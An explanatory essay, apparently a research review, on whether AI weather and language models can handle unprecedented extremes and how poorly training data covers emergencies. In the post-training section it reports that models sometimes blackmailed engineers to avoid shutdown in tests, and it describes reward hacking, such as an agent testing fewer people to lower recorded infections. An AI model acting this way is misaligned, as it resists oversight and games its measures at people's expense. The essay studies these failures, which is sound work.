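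| Strong cyclones in training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All of them | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| All of them, but with a quarter of the data removed from the other snapshots | About the same |
| None | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Much better in that basin than with none anywhere |
| None in the North Atlantic | Much better in that basin than with none anywhere |

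In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had the storm weaken at first and then recover slowly, and none reached Category 5 within five days. These models also predicted weakening when they started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data.

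Users of such a model would have had no warning that anything was wrong, because it forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the model trained on the full data set.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released as water vapor condenses, while storms at higher latitudes grow from temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, models trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as models trained on the full set. Sun and colleagues suggest that these models did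 worse on the other storms partly because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from.

Near the center of a cyclone, pressure, wind and the Earth's rotation should balance in a known way. All the models the team checked produced forecasts that broke this balance, and forecasts from models trained on the full set were no more consistent with it than those from models trained without strong cyclones. The good forecasts therefore seem to have depended on similar examples in the training data, not on having learned this law better.

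*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a different result for StormGen, a model that generates storms. Its developers withheld 96 storm windows that combined extreme duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave StormGen the opening rainfall of each one, and it produced 32 possible continuations, many of which were as long and intense as the withheld storms. But the developers had also set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, as a forecaster or a hospital's agent must.

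### New here or new everywhere

Extrapolating beyond everything in the training data is harder than transferring patterns from other places to an event that is unprecedented only where it happens. The 2024 floods in Dubai illustrate the difference. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study by Sun's group, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. In that study, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the heaviest in their training data for the region. Sun's group attributes the models' success to similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data.

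This distinction helps explain a dispute over record-breaking weather. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers and found that physics-based models still did better on records. The largest comparison in their review tested AI models on hundreds of thousands of local records for heat, cold and wind. The AI models did better on weather in general, but a physics-based model did better on the records at nearly every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

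Nearly all of that evidence concerns models that give a single forecast, which makes the comparison misleading. Suppose that after many similar mornings, the afternoon high ranges from 39 to 43 °C and averages 41. A model trained to minimize its average squared error will predict 41, the best single forecast. That forecast will be two degrees too low on days that reach 43, so anyone who scores the model only on those days will conclude that it cannot predict extremes.

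An ensemble avoids this problem by producing many forecasts, which together give the probability of each outcome. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The scores covered false alarms as well as missed records. In 2022, the AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and for almost every margin by which the record was broken, but their advantage on wind shrank for records broken by the widest margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues also caution that the ranking of models can reverse when researchers check the forecasts against a different dataset.

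In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted the heat records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of records, depending on the lead time, compared with 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent for two AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 percent, so the AI models' advantage on this measure came largely from correcting easily fixed errors. The AI models kept a smaller advantage over the corrected ensemble on scores that also counted false alarms.

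Both studies defined a record separately for each place and month. A temperature that breaks the May record in one valley may be normal in another valley a few hundred kilometers south, and the training data include both valleys. The results are strong evidence that AI models can forecast conditions that are new to a place, but they don't show that the models could forecast a kind of weather never recorded anywhere.

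In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the AI ensembles GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. For storms from 2021 to 2023 that the models tracked well enough to score, GenCast predicted location better than the European Centre's ensemble in 68 percent of cases, and FourCastNet 3 did so in 58 percent. For 41 storms from 2025, FGN predicted location better than the European Centre's ensemble in about 90 percent of cases. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and FGN did not show a similar improvement in predicting storm strength.

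Sun and colleagues' findings are compatible with the newer models' success at predicting a cyclone's location, because the winds that steer cyclones are common and even the models trained without strong cyclones predicted paths well. The newer models had also trained on decades of weather that included strong cyclones. Testing whether they can extrapolate would require retraining them without those storms, which takes a lot of computing. Even for FourCastNet, which needs relatively little, each of the 25 versions took about a week to train on four powerful chips.

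### From storms to people

Transfer should be harder for human crises than for cyclones, for two reasons. The physics of air is the same in the Atlantic and the Pacific, but a bank run in a country that insures deposits differs from one in a country that does not. Weather models also have far more data. FourCastNet was trained on 37 years of data, which comes to about 54,000 snapshots at one every six hours, while the standard list of wars between states has 95 entries.

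Language models can learn from explanations as well as examples, which FourCastNet could not, and this advantage might outweigh the problem. A language model can learn from a textbook why warm water strengthens a cyclone, or why depositors rush to withdraw their money, before a cyclone or bank run of unprecedented size happens. The cyclone experiment therefore can't show that a language model would fail in an unprecedented war or epidemic.

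Two events can look alike in their most obvious measurement and still have too little in common for examples of one to help with the other. A hospital might run out of masks because a factory has burned down or because every buyer is hoarding, and its stock figures would look identical in both cases. In the first case, a large early order protects the hospital and does little harm, but in the second it adds to the hoarding that caused the shortage. An agent that had met only the first kind of shortage would have learned the wrong response to the second, however many examples it had seen.

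A good average score also gave Sun and colleagues no evidence of how well a model would forecast the storms missing from its training data, just as a hospital agent's record on routine orders would give no evidence of how well it would handle an outbreak.

### Models that know nothing after 1913 or 1930

Training a language model only on old text is a removal experiment on a much larger scale, since the training data lack every event after a certain date. Researchers can use two recent models of this kind to measure how unexpected later events look. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

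Both teams measured surprise in bits per byte,

−log₂ p(text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a sentence describing an event. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.235 for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, an increase of 30 percent. For Talkie the figure rose from 1.138 to 1.605, or 41 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise over the twentieth century, but its surprise jumped by a similar proportion for the 38 events that came after its own cutoff.

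Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie predicted the descriptions less well for events after 1930. The decline was sharpest for the 1950s and 1960s and then leveled off. They don't explain why. New vocabulary may account for part of the decline, because a sentence about satellites or transistors contains words that were rare or unknown in 1930. The leveling off suggests that events don't keep getting harder to predict as time passes.

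These models' failures are hard to interpret because the models often lack knowledge of events before their cutoffs too. TypewriterLM's better-performing chat version could give the year and some correct details for only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, and Talkie's chat version could do so for 34.5 percent. If a model knows little about the Crimean War, its poor grasp of a later war is weak evidence of whether learning about old wars could have prepared it for new ones.

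Later text also leaked into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included later volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which the library had cataloged under 1789, the year the series began. Such leaks seem to be uncommon. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after the cutoffs, at most 0.9 percent of any model's answers contained correct information that was not in the question. But even a few leaks could spoil a test that requires a model to have seen nothing about one famous war.

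### The wrong uprising

In *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a Polish model trained on text from 1800 to 1918 completed statements about later events. It dated the heaviest fighting of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising to 1830 or 1831, the time of an earlier uprising in the city. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It described Poland as joining the European Union in 1669, apparently through a royal alliance.

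In each case the model matched a new event to the nearest thing in its training data. The same process helped the weather models with Dubai's rain, but here the old and new events resembled each other only in name. The test was a little unfair, since a well-read Pole in 1918 would probably also have taken "the Warsaw Uprising" to mean the one in 1830, and the prompts included no description of the new events that could have corrected the model's guess. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 349 million parameters, and up to 0.38 percent of its training text may date from after 1918.

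The Polish model also provides good evidence that surprise does not measure judgment. The phrase *druga wojna światowa*, "second world war", names the deadliest war in history, but its surprise score was only 0.73 bits per byte because all three words were ordinary in 1900. NKWD, the Polish initials of the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. Kocur points out that the score reflects how familiar the words are.

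A model's direct answers about the future are also hard to assess. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, when asked whether there would be a second world war, answered no because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also listed possible flashpoints, including China and Japan. Many people in 1930 would have said the same. The answer is vague enough to fit either outcome, and later text that leaked into the training data could have supplied the flashpoints.

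*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly shows that a model can assign good probabilities to answers without writing good answers itself. It tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave to authentic answers, but commercial models did much better when they had to write their own. A model could therefore assign a higher probability to accounts of an outbreak than other models do and still give worse advice about it.

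Talkie's developers also ran a small test closer to the problem of new rules. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language created about sixty years after the models' cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. Given 100 tries at each problem, the models did far worse than similar models trained on the web, though results improved slowly with model size. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

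The model had never seen a computer program in training, but it could use a new set of rules in a limited way once the prompt contained examples. The hospital's agent might likewise learn how a new disease behaves once doctors have described enough cases, but at four o'clock that afternoon it has only two reports, which contradict each other.

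## Emergencies in fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement-learning data

The hospital's agent may have learned from its pretraining corpus what supply managers do in an outbreak, but only post-training would have directly taught it which choices to make. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next words of a text, even when the text describes a terrible decision. In post-training, a person or program picks the better response, and the model becomes more likely to produce it. A few thousand such examples could therefore affect the model's conduct in an emergency more than billions of words of history.

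Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In tests with invented dilemmas, models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behavior had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. It concludes that this left a gap in the training, and that in situations like those in the tests, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including science fiction about AI.

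If the same happens in disasters, an agent whose post-training included no emergencies would act on what it learned in pretraining, including myths about disasters. This is an extrapolation, because Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, not for poor decisions in a disaster.

### Example answers and chat prompts

Published lists of fine-tuning data have no category for emergencies. The recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) covers mathematics, coding, science, tool use, agentic tasks, software engineering, dialogue, factual questions, creative writing, role-playing, safety and instruction following. Emergencies could appear under several of these headings, but the list doesn't show how often they do.

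When developers report amounts, technical subjects make up much of the data. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used 14.1 million examples, of which 30.5 percent were chat, 27.8 percent code, 20.9 percent mathematics and 16.0 percent science. Conversations in which the model works as an agent, the closest category to the hospital's situation, made up 2.4 percent. *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small model on 71.7 billion tokens, of which about 60 percent were mathematics and 24 percent code. The one dataset devoted to safety supplied 0.08 percent.

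Chat prompts cover a wider range of subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public collection, into twelve subjects. Technology and computing made up 24.0 percent, arts and entertainment 13.3 percent, lifestyle, food and travel 10.6 percent, and business and finance 10.2 percent. The paper's examples include a teacher planning a science project and someone looking for cheap accommodation in Hong Kong.

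*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a much larger set of more than a billion synthetic instructions, with 10.4 percent classed as medicine and 14.7 percent as personal life. In a set this large, even rare subjects have many examples. If, as a guess, one medical instruction in a thousand concerned an emergency, the set would contain over 100,000 such instructions.

*SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) provides a rare direct count of text about war. A program grouped fine-tuning examples by similarity of meaning and labelled each group with its most characteristic words. One group, labelled "states, war, title, context", has 11,339 examples. The words "title" and "context" suggest that many of these examples contain a passage and a question about it. A question about a passage on the American Civil War, for example, adds to topical coverage but gives a model no practice in making decisions. The count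 is also incomplete, because the program left 219,139 examples ungrouped.

### Preference pairs and practice tasks

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public preference datasets, using a language model to label each prompt by task type. Requests for information made up 51 percent of HelpSteer, 49 percent of UltraFeedback, and 37 to 38 percent of two other general collections. Planning, which is closer to what an agent does in a crisis, made up 2 to 6 percent of each. The UltraFeedback figure and the subject shares above describe the same collection, so they are not independent.

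These labels don't show whether a prompt concerns an emergency. "What are the symptoms of cholera?" is a request for information whether it comes from a student or a nurse with forty sick patients.

For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues list the public sources from which they drew their prompts.

| Type of task | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 207,156 | 54% |
| Instruction following | 152,608 | 40% |
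| Code | 22,016 | 6% |

These counts include prompts that were later removed for unsuitable difficulty, so the shares in training differed. The researchers also chose the three types themselves, and other developers include more types. *To Mix or To Merge*, for example, adds science questions and 10,229 tasks for a workplace assistant.

These figures all describe single datasets or recipes, mostly for small research models. Leading laboratories do not publish their mixtures, which may be quite different. Barber and Denain report that office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is a major area of growth in commercial training environments. An agent trained on such tasks would at least know how to place the hospital's order.

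### Emergencies that are present

Some emergencies appear in the data used to test and train models. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether a model recognizes when someone needs urgent care. Because it is a benchmark, it shows that developers measure this skill but doesn't show how they train models in it.

Safety data may include users in danger, but the category labels can mislead. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used a public safety dataset with a category for violence and physical harm. That label could apply both to a user who plans to hurt someone, whose request should be refused, and to a user who is afraid of being hurt and needs help.

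Computing probably offers the closest match to the hospital's problems. When a website fails at night, an engineer may have contradictory alerts, missing logs and a manager who is asleep. The groups in *SemiAdapt-Instruct* include 5,085 examples about network requests and authentication and 1,610 about cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. People ask such questions when a system has failed, but also when they are setting one up. Many coding tasks start with something broken, usually a program that fails its tests, but the model can typically inspect all the code, and nothing gets worse while it works.

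Anthropic has described "difficult advice" training data in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude gives careful advice. The stakes are moderately high at most, as in a dispute over the copyright of AI-generated content. An AI agent in a disaster could face a similar choice, such as whether to exceed its spending limit when nobody answers the phone.

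Most of these cases concern a single user or organization. In a society-wide emergency, the things the agent relies on may also fail.

| | One user's emergency | A society-wide emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A man's father has collapsed | An earthquake has injured thousands |
| Outside help | An ambulance will probably come | Ambulances are busy or the phones are dead |
| Information | Established first-aid advice | Conflicting reports, some of them old |
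| The agent's tools and supervisors | Working | Possibly broken or out of reach |
| Many agents making the same choice | Usually harmless | May exhaust a shared supply |

Training on the first kind could even teach a habit that fails in the second. If people consistently prefer answers that tell the user to call an ambulance, a model will learn to give that advice, which is right in nearly every ordinary case. After the earthquake, the man may need to know how to carry his father to a clinic. The model might infer this if he says the phones are dead, but its training would have given it little reason to ask whether they work.

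### Why easily scored tasks dominate

Mathematics and code are common in reinforcement learning largely because a program can score them cheaply. For a question *x* with a known answer *a(x)*, Yin and colleagues give a response *y* the reward

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in *y* equals *a(x)*, and 0 otherwise.

The hospital's choice has no *a(x)*. A simulator could reveal how the disease spreads and check whether the agent bought the right item, but this might teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the disease has a 40 percent chance of being airborne. As in the earlier example, ten staff would catch it without masks if it is airborne, and three would catch it without gowns if it spreads by touch.

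| Purchase | Chance of being the right item | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 40% | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Gowns only | 60% | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |

A grader that checks only for the right item would favor gowns, although they lead to more than twice as many infections. Counting infections instead would fix this, but only if the designer had good estimates of the harm from each mistake. In many real crises, people disagree about those estimates.

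If the simulated agent is graded on recorded infections and controls the hospital's testing budget, it could improve its score by testing fewer people. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as a top concern. One said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

Cost pushes developers in the same direction. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. A simulated regional hospital system with failing phones and competing buyers could easily be harder to build. One founder told them that laboratories focus on what is valuable and quantifiable. A rare disaster may be valuable to prepare for but is hard to quantify.

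Developers can replace the fixed answer with a reward model, which can score any response, but its judgments are less certain. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs in four general datasets. It agreed more often on code, possibly because errors such as bad syntax are easier to spot. Karouzos and colleagues found that people comparing answers to questions about engineering and cooking agreed with one another 69 to 77 percent of the time. Emergency managers comparing two evacuation plans might not agree much more often.

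One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that fine-tuning has an advantage for tasks that are hard to grade, because it needs only one good example rather than a grader that can rank every attempt. Good crisis decisions may therefore be easier to add as worked examples than as practice tasks, provided experts can agree that they are good.

### Whether preferences carry over

The shortage of emergencies in training data would matter less if preferences learned in ordinary tasks carried over to emergencies. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether preferences carry over between subjects that are closer to each other than ordinary tasks are to emergencies. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer safer answers about cybercrime and then tested them on violence and physical harm. The table shows the percentage of answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that an automated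 moderation system did not flag as unsafe. KTO and ORPO are two methods of learning from preferences.

| Training | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| Cybercrime examples, with KTO | 65.7% | 61.6% |
| Cybercrime examples, with ORPO | 47.7% | 41.9% |

With KTO, safety improved by 30 points on cybercrime and 13 on violence, so a little under half of the gain carried over. With ORPO, the model became safer on cybercrime but less safe on violence. The training method, as well as the subjects, can affect whether a preference transfers.

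Training on the new subject closed most of the gap. When Karouzos and colleagues trained models on prompts about violence, with a larger model's answers as the preferred ones, the KTO score on violence rose to about 96 percent. In a separate test on summaries, this approach made models' outputs much less varied. In a disaster, that could lead many agents to make the same mistake.

Yin and colleagues trained some models on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and others on chat, with a reward model scoring the responses. At 4 billion parameters, the chat-trained model solved 79.2 percent of problems on a mathematics test and the mathematics-trained model solved 79.8 percent. On open-ended requests, another model judged the chat-trained model's answers better than a reference model's 61.2 percent of the time, against 29.9 percent for the mathematics-trained model. The base model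 scored only 4.3 percent, so mathematics training had still helped. A rival model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did no better, at 30.3 percent. This suggests that adding more checkable tasks would be a poor way to improve answers to open-ended requests, although the requests tested were mostly everyday ones and the model could not use tools.

Training on other subjects improves tool use even less. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model scored 50.1 percent on a test of tool use after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science or instruction following left the score between 49.6 and 50.6 percent. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised it to 59.1 percent, and training on all of these together raised it to 60.7 percent. The other subjects seem to help only when training also includes some tool use.

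Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like those in the test, with example responses in which the model did nothing wrong. Its average rate of serious misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the model's reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens it fell to about 1 percent. The difficult advice data achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, even though the dilemmas in it were the user's and the model had no tools. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit its principles, the rate was 19 percent.

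These findings are compatible with the poor transfer of tool use. A model that can already send an email needs no practice to refrain from blackmail, but it may need practice to work around a data feed that has failed. Advice about emergencies might therefore teach the hospital's agent to respect its spending limit without teaching it how to find out what is in stock, though nobody seems to have tested this.

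Training a model on cases close to the test can also hide its failures in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Likewise, a hospital agent trained on one simulated outbreak could pass a test on a similar outbreak and still be unprepared for an earthquake.

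### An audit of an open dataset

A reader with some programming experience could count the emergencies in an open dataset. The preference data for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, about 255,000 documents, would be suitable.

The first step is a search with two lists of terms. One should name events, such as "earthquake", "outbreak", "evacuation" and "airstrike". The other should describe circumstances, such as "no power", "conflicting reports", "can't reach", "running out" and "system down". Since keywords are a poor way to count crises, the reader should use them only to divide the documents, then read a random sample of those that match and another of those that don't. The estimated share of emergencies is

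P = h × a + (1 − h) × b,

where *h* is the share of documents that match, *a* is the share of emergencies among the matches the reader checked, and *b* is the share among the other documents checked.

Suppose 4 percent of the documents match the search terms, and the reader finds 150 emergencies among 500 matches and four among 2,000 other documents. Then *P* is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.002, or about 1.4 percent, and the search terms caught 86 percent of the emergencies. Because four is such a small count, *P* could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7 percent, allowing for chance in that count alone.

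The reader would then label each emergency.

| Question | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Whose emergency is it? | One person's, an organization's, society-wide |
| What is the model's role? | Explains a text, gives advice, takes actions |
| What has failed? | Nothing, tools, information, supervision |
| Does anyone have to decide under a deadline? | Yes, no |
| How do the two responses differ? | In the decision, in accuracy, only in style |

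The last question matters because a preference pair about an earthquake may reward only clearer formatting. A pair shows which decision the training favors only if its two responses differ in that decision.

Two people should label the same 200 documents separately and compare their answers using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often they agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Ceron and colleagues averaged 0.66 when they labeled documents' positions on eight policy issues, with a range from 0.48 to 0.89. A low value for one question would mean that the reader needs to define its labels more clearly.

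A language model could label the whole dataset, but the reader would have to check its labels against human labels from that dataset. Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles in a news collection and 81 percent of the left-leaning documents in a sample of training data, so accuracy on one kind of text does not reliably predict accuracy on another. Because emergencies are rare, most of the model's positive labels could be false alarms, as with the tweets about casualties from Hurricane Dorian.

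In reinforcement-learning data, the prompt is only part of the task, so a check also has to cover the code for the tools and the grader. If no tool fails or returns old data, the agent gets no practice in noticing that a feed has stopped. If the grader gives points only for completing an order, the agent earns none for waiting or for finding someone with the authority to approve it.

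## Generating the missing cases

If an audit finds hardly any tasks in which a data feed fails while the supervisor is away, a developer can create synthetic ones. Researchers mainly do this by altering a real case, steering a simulator towards rare outcomes, or asking a language model to write a case.

### Turning one hurricane into another

In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic and hit eastern Canada. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy had turned sharply west and struck the east coast of the United States, a track unique in the weather records. Hakim and Agrawal looked for small changes to the weather of September 22, 2022 that would have sent Fiona the same way two days later.

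They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. With this model, a program can calculate how a slight change in the starting conditions would affect the forecast. The search repeated four steps 1,000 times:

1. Run the forecast.
2. Compare the pressure near the place where Sandy came ashore with a very low target.
3. Calculate which changes to the starting conditions would bring the two closer.
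4. Make a small change in that direction.

These steps gradually reduce the total

J = (x − g)² + αD + βN,

where *x* is the forecast value at the chosen place and *g* is the target. *D* measures how far the starting conditions have moved from the real ones, and *N* measures how abruptly the forecast changes in its first hour, which helps to keep noise out of the result. The constants α and β set the weight of these two penalties.

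The first 100 to 200 repetitions moved the storm to the American coast, and the rest made it stronger. As the table shows, a larger α keeps the starting weather closer to reality but produces a weaker storm. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. For comparison, Sandy's minimum was 940 hectopascals.

| Penalty on changes to the real weather | Lowest pressure after two days |
|---|---|
| None | 896 |
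| Standard | 919 |
| Five times the standard | 940 |
| Ten times the standard | 950 |
| No changes allowed | 976 |

Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane, especially a trough of low pressure to its west. When Hakim and Agrawal changed only the hurricane, it stayed close to its original course. The method also put four other hurricanes on Sandy's track, all with lower pressure than Sandy.

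The altered Fiona was probably very unlikely. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to it. In the altered forecast, the air in the trough cooled to −22 °C, which is colder than the record low of −21 °C for that date at a weather station in Virginia. Hakim and Agrawal suggest that combining the probability of such a trough with that of a hurricane arriving at the same time might give an estimate of the probability of the whole event.

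A developer could similarly alter a real hospital log, for instance by making the supervisor unreachable. But no equations describe what the staff would do next, so someone would have to use judgment to work out the consequences.

### Steering a simulator and correcting the odds

Rare-event sampling starts with many simulations of the same period, copies those heading towards the rare outcome and ends some of the others. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study week-long heat waves in France and the American Midwest.

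The experiment ran 400 simulated summers, each starting on July 2, in PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. Every five days, a much faster AI model made 100 forecasts of each summer's temperature in the first week of August. Early in July the program let all the summers run so that they would diverge. Later it copied those with the hottest average forecasts and ended some of the coolest, adding a tiny disturbance to each copy so that it would develop differently.

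Copying makes the rare outcome look more common than it is, so the program has to correct for it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulations of an outbreak, and the main supplier fails in 100 of them. A tenth of those end with no masks anywhere in the region, and none of the other 900 do. Ordinary simulation would produce about ten such disasters. If the program instead stops the 900 and continues ten copies of each of the 100, it produces about 100 disasters with the same amount of computing.

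Disasters now make up 10 percent of the results, although the simulator's true figure is 1 percent. The correction gives each case a weight of

p / q,

where *p* is its probability in the original simulator and *q* is its probability after the copying. Here the weight is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1, so the 100 disasters count as ten.

With these weights, Lancelin and colleagues used 400 summers to estimate the frequency of heat waves that occur once in 50,000 years. An ordinary set of 400 summers gave accurate estimates only up to about once in 50 years. For heat waves expected once in 10,000 years, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, though by one measure the gain in efficiency for France never exceeded a factor of 25.

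The method depends on forecasting which simulated summers will become hot. When the program instead copied summers that were already hot, it missed the most extreme heat waves. The AI model could not replace the climate model, because on its own it gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves expected about once a decade.

An agent may need to practice on many more disasters than it will meet, because mistakes during disasters do so much harm. But if the developer discards the weights that correct for the extra disasters, the agent could learn that a tenth of outbreaks leave a region without masks. It might then order far too many masks at the first sign of an outbreak, which would help cause a shortage. A developer could avoid this by training the agent's decisions on the enlarged set of disasters and its probability estimates on the weighted set.

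### Cases written by language models

Developers of self-driving cars use simulations partly because recordings of real traffic often contain no examples of the rarest dangers. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues note in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that older ways of generating scenes, such as fixed rules, often produced scenes that were unrealistic or too similar. Language models produce more varied scenes, but it is harder to tell whether those scenes are realistic.

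Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, reduced this problem by starting from real scenes. They had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each scene in five layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and conditions such as the weather. They then prompted it to make the scene unusual by changing only one layer. For example, it might add an animal to a city street without changing the junction or the rain.

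The measure of originality was each new layer's similarity to its closest match among the same layers in all the real scenes. A low similarity means that the case is new to the dataset, but an impossible case would also score low.

In *What Will Happen Next*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write whole emergency scenarios. Their system uses accidents from several fields to invent a starting event in another field, such as a fire in a waste bin on a subway platform. It then writes several possible continuations and checks whether each event agrees with professional books and manuals and follows from the one before. If an event fails either check, the model rewrites it.

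The checks are meant to catch errors such as an electric car that can supposedly travel 500 kilometers on a 5 percent charge, or fire trucks on an underground platform. In tests on subway emergencies with one language model, they raised the share of events without factual errors from 86.7 to 93.8 percent, and the share of steps that followed logically from 83.3 to 91.7 percent.

These rates are still too low for long scenarios. If errors are independent and 93.8 percent of events are correct, about 18 percent of three-event scenarios contain at least one factual error, and nearly half of ten-event scenarios do. Hu and colleagues also found that the logic weakened as scenarios grew longer.

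Developers can make a task for AI agents harder until a model fails. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) had one model write a task for a simulated phone or computer and another attempt it. Whenever the second model succeeded, the first added a complication, such as a time limit or a step that had to come before another. A person then revised the task, and two experts checked that an agent could discover every hidden requirement without guessing.

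They kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. A similar rule would suit reinforcement learning, since a model learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt. For the hospital's agent, the process might start with a simple shortage, stop the data feed once the agent could handle the shortage, and then make the supervisor unreachable.

The best of the 16 models met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the 205 tasks, but newer models have since replaced those tested. The tasks were also much smaller in scale than a crisis. A typical request in the "catastrophic risk" category was to delete old documents to free up space, and a careless agent might destroy the only copy of something important. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected tasks that models failed, so their collection shows where agents are weak but not how often those situations arise.

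### Whether invented cases help with real ones

A generated case is useful for training only if it improves a model's performance on real cases. Most of the work above measures something else, such as the strength of a storm, the novelty of a street scene or the logic of a story. Hakim and Agrawal leave training on altered storms to future research, and Lancelin and colleagues only propose their heat waves as training data for AI weather models.

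The use of generated data is further ahead in driving. Hubert and colleagues write that such data have made the systems that perceive the road and plan a car's movements considerably more robust, though they are summarizing other people's research and did not measure this themselves. In their survey of generated data for extreme events, Gu and colleagues count infectious outbreaks and earthquakes among the underexplored subjects.

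Kutasov and colleagues used generated examples to sharply reduce misconduct by language-model agents, which gives some idea of the possible benefit. But their tests were also invented, and they did not measure how well the model managed an emergency.

The cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues would be a good basis for a more direct test. Researchers could take the training set without strong cyclones, add altered storms, and see whether forecasts of real Category 5 storms improved. They would train a second group of models with the same number of generated ordinary storms instead, to check whether any extra data would help as much.

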